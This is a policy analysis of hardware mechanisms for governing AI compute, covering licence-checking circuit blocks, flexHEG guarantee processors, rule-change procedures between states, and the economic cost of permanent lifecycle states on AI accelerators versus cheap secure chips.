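Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the licence check from firmware into the circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. Every block has its own allowance, which works like credit on a prepaid phone:

- The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.
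- A valid licence raises it by a set amount.
- Each authorised operation lowers it by one.
- At zero, the block stops the function it controls.

To get a licence, a block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes the number to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit. An old licence won't work because it contains the wrong number. The main design stores no secrets on the chip.

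To run the chip without permission, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Petrie's goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so a few unlocked chips would not count as failure.

The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. For an H100 with 80 billion transistors, the sum is:

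- 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 0.4 billion transistors
- 0.4 billion ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

The arithmetic is right, but transistor share is only a rough guide to area share. Designers pack memory more tightly than logic, and the calculation leaves out the wiring that connects the blocks. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical design.

Petrie estimates that a chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which fits roughly 1,000 blocks better than 10,000. Ten thousand blocks, each sending a 128-bit number, would send 160 kilobytes. Either amount is tiny for a network, but Petrie notes that any outgoing data may worry the owner of a data centre that is deliberately cut off from the internet.

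The public key is the most permanent part of this design. Petrie builds it into the circuit instead of using fuses, so that nobody can install the wrong key after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. This also means that no update can replace it. If the matching private key leaked, whoever held it could license every chip with that circuit. If all copies of the private key were lost, the chips would stop working permanently once they used up their remaining allowances.

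Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Using different keys is awkward when the key is built in, because each new key would need at least a small change to the pattern the foundry prints.

Another version of the block counts licences with fuses instead of generating random numbers. Five years of daily licences would use 1,825 fuses, so Petrie allows 2,000 per block. Once all the fuses were used, the block could presumably accept no more licences, which would give the chip a built-in end date.

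### Limits on connections and workloads

RAND's fixed set is a group of accelerators that exchange data quickly only among themselves. Its membership has to be changeable, because otherwise the set would shrink each time a chip failed. But an outside chip could take a member's place unless each member's identity were permanent.

The permitted size of the group also needs to be changeable. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar limit, under which a chip could run without a licence if it belonged to a small cluster with slow links to the outside. The rule makes sense only while a cluster that size can't do anything very dangerous, and better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of chips.

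Other proposals regulate the work a chip does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes firmware that would allow only approved functions. It might, for example, block training a model across more than 16 GPUs, or allow training only for models that an international authority had approved. The rule would be in changeable firmware, and rollback protection would stop the owner from returning to a version without it.

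Baker and colleagues consider "compliance-locked" chips, which would refuse to do work that breaks the rules, even in a data centre that inspectors didn't know about. In one version, a chip would slow down unless the inspecting side regularly checked signed records of the chip's work and confirmed that it was following the rules. In a more ambitious version, the chip would check this entirely by itself.

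The signed records depend on what Baker and colleagues call permanent secure boot, because an owner who could turn it off could also leave work out of the records. But the definition of compliance has to be changeable, and even the power to approve firmware might pass from the maker to the inspecting side. Baker and colleagues warn that one state could use such a lock against another. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, or letting the inspecting side see every licence but not refuse any.

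Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most general proposal. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. It can read the data and instructions that pass through and block work that breaks a rule. The rules might limit the total computation used to train a model, require safety tests during training, or stop a finished model from moving to unprotected chips. These rules are software because the *flex HEGs memo* of 2024 called for rules that decision-makers could change "without retooling the hardware".

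Even a very capable guarantee processor can't detect a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which looks the same on the chip whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

### Which parts are permanent?

In most of the designs, the permanent parts are anchors, which every other check relies on, while the rules stay changeable. The anchors have different drawbacks, as this table shows.

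| Anchor | Risk if someone can reverse it | Risk if nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's identity | One chip passes for another | The chip can't replace a stolen identity key |
| Key that approves licences or rules | An owner installs a friendlier authority's key | A leaked key stays valid, and a lost one leaves chips without an authority |
| Minimum firmware version | An owner brings back firmware without the rule | A chip can't return to an older version that worked better |
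| Retirement | A chip on record as scrapped goes back to work | An owner loses a chip retired by mistake |
| Disablement after tampering | A tampered chip goes back to work | A false alarm destroys a good chip |

The approval key is the least settled of these. Petrie's 2024 design puts the key in updatable firmware, while the 2025 design puts it in the circuit itself. Firmware is safer if regulators are likely to change, and the circuit is safer if the maker or the factory might be dishonest. Neither is obviously right for a chip that will be used under several governments.

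The minimum firmware version can't be lowered, but somebody has to raise it. Petrie warns that if the maker releases one flawed version, chips that haven't updated since could keep using it indefinitely. Something else, such as a licence or an expiry date, has to make owners update.

Of the governance aims, retiring a chip most closely matches an existing lifecycle state. Baker and colleagues propose letting inspectors check the owners and locations of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. A permanent scrap state could make the last entry in a chip's ownership and location record harder to reverse, although a scrapped OpenTitan chip cannot sign a statement about its own state.

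When the response to tampering is permanent, it matters who can trigger it. Petrie and colleagues describe an optional response that would blow many tiny fuses on the AI chip and permanently disable it. They would keep this system completely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. An authority could then stop a chip reversibly by letting its licence expire, but only physical interference could destroy it. This seems sensible for hardware as expensive as an accelerator.

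Reversibility also depends on someone being able and willing to reverse the change. If a licensing authority collapsed or refused to act, a chip that needed only a new licence to work would be as useless to its owner as a scrapped one.

### A promise that nobody can withdraw

The best argument for making the rules permanent too is that others can rely on them. Suppose two rival countries agree to limit how large a model they train. If each country can change the rule on its own chips, each has to worry that the other will do so as soon as it sees an advantage. A rule that neither can change would stay in force even after a new president or a change of policy.

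Petrie and colleagues make a similar argument for rules that only several countries together can change. Even a powerful country would find it hard to abandon such rules alone, so smaller countries could trust its promises more. Permanence would also protect the chip's owner, since a regulator couldn't add new demands after the sale. David Dalrymple, who developed the original flexHEG idea, wanted the rules to limit all later rules, which would have stopped any update from forcing chips to report on their users.

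However, a permanent rule binds a chip, not the country that owns it. Petrie and colleagues note that a country able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing new ones without the restrictions. Petrie and Aarne also cite an estimate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for the most advanced AI development between 2.7 and 3.9 years after its successor comes out, so a permanent promise about those chips would matter until roughly then.

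Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simple model to work out when two rival powers would keep an agreement. They give continued cooperation a value of 1. If one power breaks the agreement, a race follows, and the expected value of breaking it first is:

- value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning

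The agreement is stable if this comes to less than 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe, which gives 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times the chance of winning. Breaking the agreement is then worthwhile only if that chance is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, so the result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. Losing the race is also as bad as a catastrophe in the model, and Aarne and Petrie admit that this probably makes cheating look less attractive than it is.

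Automatic enforcement prevents ordinary violations, but it also increases the advantage a country would gain by secretly finding a way around it, since its rival's chips would still be restricted. Permanence would presumably make this worse, because the rival couldn't lift the rule on its own chips even after discovering the cheating.

### Rules that age

A limit on computation can become too strict over time. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, but Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading systems had doubled about every six months over 13 years. At that pace, it would grow 64-fold during an accelerator's three-year life. One group of researchers has already recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26. Legislators can update the threshold because the law lets them, but they couldn't if it were set in a chip's fuses.

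The same limit can also become too loose as developers learn to do more with less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this trend could make agreements harder to enforce. A fixed limit could therefore block harmless large projects while permitting dangerous small ones.

Authorities change as well. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to report large training runs, and another order revoked it in January 2025. Hardware takes longer to change. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new governance hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, or 3.7 to 7.9 years including the time for older chips to become obsolete. Whoever chose a permanent rule would have to choose it years before it covered most of the important chips, and a different government might be in power by then.

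A rule may also be wrong from the start. Baker and colleagues warn that a technical rule, such as a maximum number of training operations, may not match the harm it is supposed to prevent. They recommend reviewing thresholds regularly as understanding improves, which is very hard to reconcile with storing the threshold itself in permanent memory.

These objections apply much less to anchors. A chip's identity doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve, and a scrapped chip's status doesn't need yearly review. The approval key is again the exception, because it ties the chip to a particular authority.

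### A fixed procedure for changing the rules

A commitment can be binding without being permanent. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which owners put their own chips under a rule for a set period. The owner can't withdraw early, and other parties can verify the commitment. Each side could promise to renew some time before the period ends, so that if one side failed to do so, the other would have some warning before the commitment lapsed.

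For rules that apply to everyone, flexHEG's main compromise is to fix the procedure for changing them. The basic version by Aarne and Petrie works like this:

- During assembly, each guarantee processor receives the public keys of a group of approvers, probably major states or groups of states.
- Every approver must sign a change to the rules.
- Each version of the rules expires, for example after three months. The chip then needs a newer version, or it locks.
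- If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a smaller share of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

Requiring every signature stops one group from writing rules against another. Expiry dates stop owners from keeping old rules that suit them better. The extension stops a single approver from shutting down all the chips by refusing to sign, but some approvers could secretly use it to extend an old version for themselves after agreeing to a stricter one.

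Aarne and Petrie also consider voting, in which a change needs *k* of *n* votes. They say that a state with *n* − *k* votes could block a change alone, but it would need *n* − *k* + 1. If a change needs 7 of 10 votes, for example, a state needs 4 votes to block it, because with only 3 it couldn't stop the other 7 from approving it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, so they concentrate on the version where everyone must sign.

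This compromise keeps the rules current, but it makes the choice of approvers very important. A country that later became a leading AI power would have no key in the older chips. Petrie and Aarne allow for updates that change how the chip accepts later updates, so the existing approvers could presumably admit a new one. They could also remove a protection that smaller states had relied on in the same way, so the procedure would be permanent only as long as the approvers wanted it to be.

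Dalrymple's limits on later rules would close that gap, but Petrie and colleagues think they are probably not feasible in early versions. The designers would need a formal language precise enough to define ideas such as a "backdoor". They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever update, so any mistake in it would be permanent. There would also be little guarantee that those with power over the rules would agree to limit themselves.

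A simpler protection is a baseline ruleset, a restrictive set of rules that the chip returns to when its current rules expire. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee owners some uses, such as small computations, whatever the approvers decided. As with other permanent rules, designers couldn't reliably fix a loophole later.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Designers could get much the same effect by letting owners refuse updates, since owners would accept only those that added options. A lifecycle record also moves in one direction, but a chip loses functions when it enters production, whereas a ratchet would add them. A ratchet could be suitable just after a serious AI accident, if people wanted to start with very strict rules. But if the first version had a flaw, nobody could force owners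 to install the repair, and new evidence of danger could never lead to a stricter rule.

### Two meanings of "development"

OpenTitan's DEV and PROD states separate debugging from ordinary use. AI policy also needs to distinguish developing a system from operating it, but it uses these words differently. In AI policy, development mostly means training a model, and operation, usually called deployment, means running the finished model for its users.

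Aarne and Petrie use the policy meaning when they suggest different rules for research chips and deployment chips. Any major country might be able to halt work on the research chips by withholding approval. The deployment chips would follow a baseline ruleset that prevented research but let existing services continue.

A DEV state would not create this division. Companies train advanced models on production chips with signed firmware, and they don't need hardware debugging to do it. An engineer tracing a fault in that firmware needs a chip with debug access, but may never train a model on it. A ban on using chips in the DEV state would therefore block the engineer's work without affecting the training run.

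A lifecycle state can easily control debugging because debugging has its own connection, which the hardware can close. Training has no connection of its own and uses the same circuits as running a model. Both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, though training also adjusts the model's own numbers to improve its results. In some kinds of training, the model produces many answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones, so part of the training is running the model.

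Hardware limits can make a chip less suitable for training. Two of the eight agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would limit a chip's speed or the precision of its arithmetic. Such limits could slow some training a lot while leaving many trained models usable. But like the limits on export chips, they would also affect scientific work.

Ansari reports that software classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. At that rate, a classifier would misjudge about 50 jobs in every 1,000. That accuracy might be good enough for a cloud company deciding which customers to question, but it is a poor basis for changing a chip permanently. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who are trying to hide what they are doing. The classifiers would also need updates as training methods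 changed, so they belong with the changeable rules.

The closest published idea to an operation-only chip is probably a list of approved tasks. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign particular tasks as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. Any chip could then do those tasks without a licence, and users might need one only for development. This would separate training from deployment quite well, but through signed software rather than a lifecycle state. Petrie and colleagues intend these approvals to be irrevocable, even by a later authority. They also warn that people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release, and by then no one could withdraw the approval.

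## What does a permanent state cost when the chip is an AI accelerator?

People will sometimes apply the permanent parts of a governance scheme to the wrong chip. A company that ruins a microcontroller this way throws it out and uses another. But an AI accelerator costs about as much as a new car, is hard to replace while supply is short, and may be collateral for a loan.

### Price, volume and supply

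The closest thing to a standard price for a secure microcontroller is the price of a secure element, a small chip that protects keys in products such as payment cards and phones. MarketPublishers' *Global Secure Element (SE) Chips Market Growth 2026-2032* (2026) gives an average price of about $2 and production of about 1.8 billion units in 2025. These are rough commercial estimates, and the volume depends heavily on what counts as a secure element. ABI Research counted 4.08 billion SIM cards and 2.94 billion payment cards shipped that year.

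According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said the company had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (H100s and H200s) for $100 billion by October 2025, excluding China. That averages $25,000 each, although Epoch AI estimates nearer $30,000 from Nvidia's accounts. Huang priced the newer B200 at $30,000 to $40,000.

| | Secure element | AI accelerator |
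|---|---|---|
| Price | About $2 | About $25,000 (H100 or H200); $30,000 to $40,000 (B200) |
| Volume | About 1.8 billion made in 2025 | About 20 million shipped in total by late 2025 |
| Supply | About a quarter of factory capacity unused in 2025 | Short of memory in late 2025 |

The 20 million figure comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* and covers the five largest designers. Secure element makers produced about 90 times as many chips in 2025 alone.

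The difference in supply matters almost as much as the price. In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging by value, according to Epoch AI. A Micron executive called the memory shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. But while memory is short, a maker that loses an accelerator can't simply order more parts and build another.

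Scarcity varies with a chip's age. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, found signs that demand for new H200s was falling, even though those already installed were fully used. A buyer who lost an H200 could probably replace it sooner than a buyer who lost one of the newest chips.

The $2 price also understates some losses. Once a secure microcontroller is built into a product, a mistake may disable the whole product. Google ships OpenTitan chips in Chromebooks, for example, and a laptop costs far more than its security chip.

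### Chips set aside for development

A company that uses OpenTitan's design has to keep separate DEV chips for its engineers. Setting aside 1,000 secure elements at $2 each would cost $2,000.

The cost of keeping 1,000 B200s for development depends on whether the maker could have sold them. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. If the maker can easily produce more, the development chips cost it about $6.4 million. If memory or packaging limits production, each development chip means one fewer sale, and at $35,000 per chip the maker gives up $35 million in revenue.

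Nvidia could afford either amount. It had shipped about 3 million Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, by October 2025, so 1,000 chips would be about one in every 3,000 shipped. The cost would be harder to absorb for a small chip designer, or for a server maker that had to buy development chips at full price to test its own firmware.

A development chip could recover some of its cost by doing useful work. OpenTitan's DEV state lets a chip run code, so an accelerator in a similar state could presumably be used in its maker's own data centre when engineers didn't need it. But this would put fully working accelerators with open debug access into everyday use, and a governing authority would probably want to watch those chips most closely. Caliptra, which has no DEV state, avoids the need for a separate stock of development chips by letting engineers temporarily unlock production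 chips.

### How fuses already affect a chip's price

Makers of large chips already use permanent states to sell chips with faults. A large chip is likely to have a fault somewhere, and throwing away every faulty one would be very expensive. Designers therefore build each chip from many copies of the same block and plan to sell it with a few copies switched off. After testing, the maker disables the faulty blocks, often by setting fuses, and sells the chips with the most faults as a cheaper model.

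Suppose a chip has 100 identical blocks, each with an independent 2% chance of a fault. The chance that every block works is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If the maker sells the chip with 95 blocks switched on, it can accept up to five faulty blocks, and about 98% of chips qualify. It may be able to sell most of the others as a model with 90 blocks. Real chips also have shared parts that must work, so actual yields are lower. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that chip size and yield vary between accelerators.

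A maker can also disable working blocks if it has more orders for the cheaper model than faulty chips to fill them. An export model made by switching off part of an ordinary chip would be similar. Buyers already accept that a fuse can permanently distinguish two products made from the same silicon.

Mistakes with this kind of permanence cost fairly little. If the maker switches off too many blocks, it can still sell the chip as a cheaper model and loses only the difference in price, whereas a lifecycle state that stopped the chip working would leave it with nothing to sell. The maker also decides before the sale, while it still owns the chip.

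The loss also depends on when a chip has to be scrapped. By late 2025, memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, packaging 15% and logic 13%, according to Epoch AI. At those shares, the logic in a chip that costs $6,400 to make would cost about $830. A maker that finds a fault in the logic before adding the memory loses roughly that amount. But an OpenTitan chip enters its production state only after packaging and a second round of tests. If an accelerator followed the same order, its maker would take the permanent step after paying for the memory and packaging too, when the loss would be largest.

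### Failures in large clusters

Accelerators fail often, but most failures don't mean the chip is dead. The best-known figures, published in 2024, come from Meta's training of Llama 3. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report from Lablup, a maker of cluster-management software, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours.

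In *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, McNulty (2026) traces a widely used failure rate of about 9% a year to the same Meta data. However, Meta counted interruptions to training, and an interrupted chip may work again after a restart.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent data from Meta, covering 678 interruptions during training on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, and at least 32% came from the GPU itself or its memory. Other hardware causes included storage drives, network cables and server maintenance. The GPU's high-bandwidth memory was the largest single cause, at 23%. This memory is in the same package as the processor, so an operator can't replace it separately as they might in a desktop computer.

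Other clusters have different weak points. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analyzed two and a half years of error records and found that memory went more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware. It also estimated that large systems would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than their work requires, to cover for those out of service.

Lablup studied a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs and recorded 17 failures in 55 days. The GPU driver gave an error code for ten of them. Nvidia recommended restarting the program for two of these, resetting the GPU for six and rebooting the server for two. It did not recommend replacing the chip for any of them. Some servers did keep causing trouble, though, and three of the 63 accounted for more than half of the times that operators left a server out of a job.

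*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites two very different figures for the share fixed by restarting on the same hardware. The share was 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The remaining failures don't all need a new chip, because *Leto*'s category for them includes hardware resets as well as repairs and replacements.

### What would a one-way return do to repairs?

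A permanent return state would matter for chips that go back to their maker, because a chip that entered it could never return to service, as is the case for an OpenTitan chip in RMA. It would make no difference to a chip that needs only a restart.

Nvidia also uses the abbreviation RMA, but for the administrative process of returning hardware. According to Nvidia's service manual for the DGX GB200, a customer needs an RMA number to return a system or component and may fit only replacement parts supplied by Nvidia. The number identifies the return and doesn't by itself imply any change to the chip's lifecycle state. Nvidia therefore already controls official repairs, but it can still repair a part and use it again.

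*ReviveMoE* (2026), another paper on recovery, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the supplier. This makes a rough estimate possible. Suppose the rate is 2% a month, and one failure in ten is an accelerator that the maker could have repaired but a one-way return state would end. The one in ten is an assumption. The sum for every 100 accelerators over four years is:

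- 48 months × 2 failures × 1/10 = 9.6 accelerators lost
- average value left when each is lost = half the purchase price
- total loss = 9.6 × 1/2 = 4.8% of what the 100 accelerators cost

The loss would be $120 million for 100,000 accelerators at $25,000 each, but $9,600 for the same number of $2 chips, which would not be worth paying an engineer to repair.

Nvidia's warranty costs offer a loose check on the 2.4% annual loss assumed above. Warranty Week's *U.S. Semiconductor Warranty Expenses* (2026) reports that Nvidia paid $894 million in claims in 2025, up from $81 million in 2024. If Nvidia had spent all of that on new accelerators at a production cost of $6,400 each, it could have replaced about 140,000, or 2% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips it had sold by October 2025. But the claims also cover other products, and a repair may cost much less than a new chip. Nvidia (2026)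 reported $2.9 billion set aside for warranties in April, so it expects more claims.

A one-way return state would cause the most difficulty with the faults that are hardest to diagnose, such as silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. Engineers might want full debug access to find such a fault, but getting it would mean permanently retiring the chip before they knew whether it was to blame. A temporary unlock like Caliptra's would let them return the chip to service if it was healthy.

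### AMD's locked processors

Some server processors already have a permanent state that outlasts the first owner. Platform Secure Boot, a feature of AMD's server processors, lets a server maker tie a processor to its own machines. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB* explains that the feature blows one-time fuses in the processor. Starting an unlocked processor in a machine that uses the feature can be enough to lock it. The processor will then probably not work if a later owner moves it to another company's server.

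Dell adopted the feature early, and Lenovo later brought it to desktop computers. Its purpose was security, not control of the used market. Dell told ServeTheHome, a server review website, that the feature protects against attacks that hide in firmware for long periods. A reversible lock would have been weaker, because an attacker who could undo it could install other firmware.

Much of the loss fell on people who had no part in the decision. The first owner, who keeps the processor in its original server, may never notice the lock. Years later, someone takes the processor out and finds that fewer buyers can use it. ServeTheHome criticised the feature for shortening the useful life of working hardware and adding to electronic waste. It also reported that some sellers have started to state which processors are locked, but mostly for AMD's server range.

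Buyers can't tell a processor with an undisclosed lock from one without, which can lower the price of both. If a working processor is worth $1,000 to a buyer and one in five for sale is locked to a machine the buyer doesn't have, a cautious buyer will offer at most $800 for any of them. A reliable way to read a chip's state before buying would solve this problem but would not restore the value of the locked chips.

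AMD's lock left a processor with some value because the processor still worked in one company's machines. A governance lock could be milder or harsher, depending on what it tied the chip to. Accelerators may also lose less value because they often stay with their original equipment. Most Blackwell chips are in 72-chip racks that cost roughly $3 million each. A lock that tied chips to their rack would matter little to someone who bought the whole rack, but more to an operator who wanted to break up an old rack for spares.

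### Loans that depend on working chips

Companies increasingly borrow against their accelerators, which they rarely do with microcontrollers. In March 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion in what it described as the largest chip-backed deal of its kind. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that the chips and a customer contract secure the loan.

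The customer contract may matter more to a lender than the chips' resale price. According to *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing VC, CoreWeave can borrow at 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate when its customer is a very large cloud company. With weaker customers, it pays 4.5 to 5.5 points above the benchmark for broadly the same hardware. On a $1 billion loan, the difference is at least $22.5 million a year. A lower resale price might therefore worry a lender less than expected, but a permanent state that stopped the chips working would also end the income from the contract.

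McNulty describes a $5 billion loan to the AI company xAI that lets the lenders seize its cluster of 200,000 GPUs if it defaults and rent it out until they recover their money. If accelerators could be scrapped without a token, as OpenTitan chips can, a borrower about to lose its chips could destroy them, or threaten to. A lender would probably want a say in who could trigger any terminal state (one that permanently ends a chip's useful life).

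Lenders could also benefit from a permanent record. McNulty argues that a cluster's value depends on how its owner has set it up and how well it is running, and that the people pricing the loan can't see either. Attestation could at least confirm that a chip exists, is genuine and is still in its production state, though it would not show whether the cluster's cooling is adequate.

The cost of wrongly locking an accelerator also depends on how long accelerators remain useful. Blake (2026), in *Nvidia AI Chips Pitched as Collateral in SpaceX Debt Deal*, reports that Huang puts their productive life at seven to eight years, while most lenders assume four. If a $25,000 chip loses value evenly, wrongly locking it after three years would cost $6,250 on a four-year life and $15,625 on an eight-year life.

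Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) found that banks and investors value the chips at less than Nvidia does. According to Blake, Nvidia has promised to cover up to 25% of the chips' remaining value in some deals. It would therefore share the loss if a permanent state made used chips harder to sell. Nvidia has also discussed chip-backed loans with insurers, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips*.

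### The expected cost of a mistake

A simple formula puts the two kinds of chip on the same scale:

- expected loss = number of chips × share wrongly moved to a terminal state × (value in use − salvage value)

Take 100,000 chips of each kind and suppose that 0.1% of them, or 100 chips, wrongly enter a terminal state (an assumed rate, not a measured one). For simplicity, assume that each chip's value in use equals its purchase price and that its salvage value is zero. The last column of the table shows the cost if someone could reverse the mistake after a week, so that each chip loses only that week of an assumed four-year life.

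| Chip | Price | Loss if permanent | Loss if reversed after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure element | $2 | $200 | About $1 |
| H100 or H200 | $25,000 | $2.5 million | About $12,000 |
| B200 | $35,000 | $3.5 million | About $17,000 |

The permanent loss is 0.1% of what the owner paid in every row, but a higher chip price makes reversal worth paying for. Spread over all 100,000 chips, the H100 mistakes cost $25 per chip, so a way to undo them would pay for itself if it cost less than about $25 per chip. The equivalent for a secure element is a fifth of a cent, which wouldn't cover the cost of looking into a complaint.

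The loss is smaller if a wrongly locked chip has salvage value. An H100 that could still work in one company's machines, as AMD's processors can, might keep half its value, which would reduce the loss to $1.25 million. Scarcity increases the loss, because an owner who waits months for a replacement also loses the income the chip would have earned.

The table leaves out the effect on other chips. In ordinary large-scale training, every GPU has to work at the same time, so one that stops can halt the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues found that recovery took up to ten minutes with about 100,000 GPUs. If those GPUs cost $25,000 each and last four years, ten minutes of their time is worth about $12,000. A hundred wrong locks, each at a different time, would therefore waste about $1.2 million, even if every lock could be reversed. Salpekar and colleagues developed a method that cuts the delay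 to three minutes, which would reduce the waste to about $360,000.

An average loss also doesn't show the risk of one very large mistake. The 0.1% could mean that 100 of the 100,000 chips fail separately, or that there is a one in a thousand chance of someone wrongly locking all of them. The expected loss is $2.5 million in both cases, but in the second the actual loss would be either nothing or $2.5 billion. The second case is plausible because factories work in batches, so one error can affect a whole production run, as it did with Lenovo's servers. Wrongly locking 100,000 secure elements would cost $200,000, which a chipmaker could absorb.

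### How much extra cost is acceptable?

The high price of accelerators also makes extra security hardware cheap by comparison. Adding a separate $2 secure element to a $25,000 accelerator would raise its price by 0.008%. Built-in circuits such as Caliptra's lifecycle controller take up a similarly tiny share of the chip. A maker of $2 chips has to justify every cent, but an accelerator maker could add a much better security chip without buyers noticing the difference in price.

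There are also far fewer AI chips than secure elements. Adding a $2 part to each of the 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 would have cost $40 million. Adding it to all 1.8 billion secure elements made in 2025 would have cost $3.6 billion and doubled their price. Having fewer chips also lets a maker check each one more carefully before taking a permanent step.

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that AI developers would typically tolerate 1% to 2% in extra cost for flexHEG, the proposal to attach a guarantee processor to each accelerator. They suggest the limit would rise to 5% if regulations required flexHEG and 20% if leaders strongly supported it. For a $25,000 chip, those limits would be $250 to $500, $1,250 and $5,000.

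A $2 security part is far below the lowest limit, and so is the $25 expected cost of mistakes at an error rate of 0.1%. If wrongly locked chips had no salvage value, the error rate would have to reach 1% before mistakes alone reached that limit. The one-way return state is much more expensive, at an estimated 4.8%. That is nearly all of what developers might accept under regulation, before adding the cost of the security hardware. The estimate depends on an assumed share of repairable chips, but even a quarter of that cost would exceed 1%.

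Physical protection also makes accelerators harder to maintain and repair if it seals them in an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to leave accelerators about as reliable as before, either by allowing regular maintenance or by setting up systems to keep working when some parts fail. The second option requires more spare accelerators, and Cui's estimate suggests that operators of large systems already need thousands of spares for every 100,000 GPUs in use.

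Delay could cost more than the added circuits. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a buyer gets per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, or grown by about 2.3% a month. If adding permanent states held up a new generation of accelerators by one month, buyers would get roughly 2.3% less computing power per dollar, a loss greater than Petrie and Aarne's limit for typical circumstances. A maker could avoid most of this cost by including the circuits from the start of a design, but it would then have to choose the states years before the chip went on sale.

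## Would makers, buyers and governments accept permanent states?

A bank is willing to pay for payment-card chips with a permanent production state because the lock protects the bank's own secrets. The owner of an AI accelerator has little reason to pay for a governance lock, which would limit where the chip runs or what it trains, while most of the benefit would go to other countries or to the public.

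Chip owners accept location tracking when they control it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect against theft. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An opinion piece, DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, accepts that firms have commercial reasons to verify location but objects to a government mandate, which it says would suggest to foreign buyers that Washington was taking control of American AI technology.

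A government can also offer buyers looser export controls in return. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill to make exporters track AI chips, suggests that better detection of smuggling could lead to such loosening and to larger shipments to partner countries. Suppose a lock adds $500 to the cost of a $25,000 accelerator but saves a foreign buyer a six-month wait for an export licence. At the rate Epoch AI gives for improvement in computing power per dollar, a chip that arrives six months late offers about 13% less computing power than the same money would then buy. That is a loss of roughly $3,200, so the buyer should accept the lock.

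The bargain looks worse if the lock is permanent, because the government can later withdraw what it offered in return, as it did with Nvidia's A800. A careful buyer would want the lock to end when that happened, which only a changeable state allows.

### A few makers, and one very large one

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres, according to the news agency Xinhua. Its main rivals depend on many of the same suppliers. TSMC fabricates leading accelerators for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and does much of the advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.

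An industry this concentrated could in principle agree on a common set of lifecycle states fairly quickly. The four companies that govern Caliptra already publish a shared design. But they don't have to use what they agree on, and Nvidia, one of the four, still documents its own root of trust. A voluntary standard that Nvidia ignored would not cover a very large share of the relevant chips, so Nvidia could effectively block one without having a formal veto.

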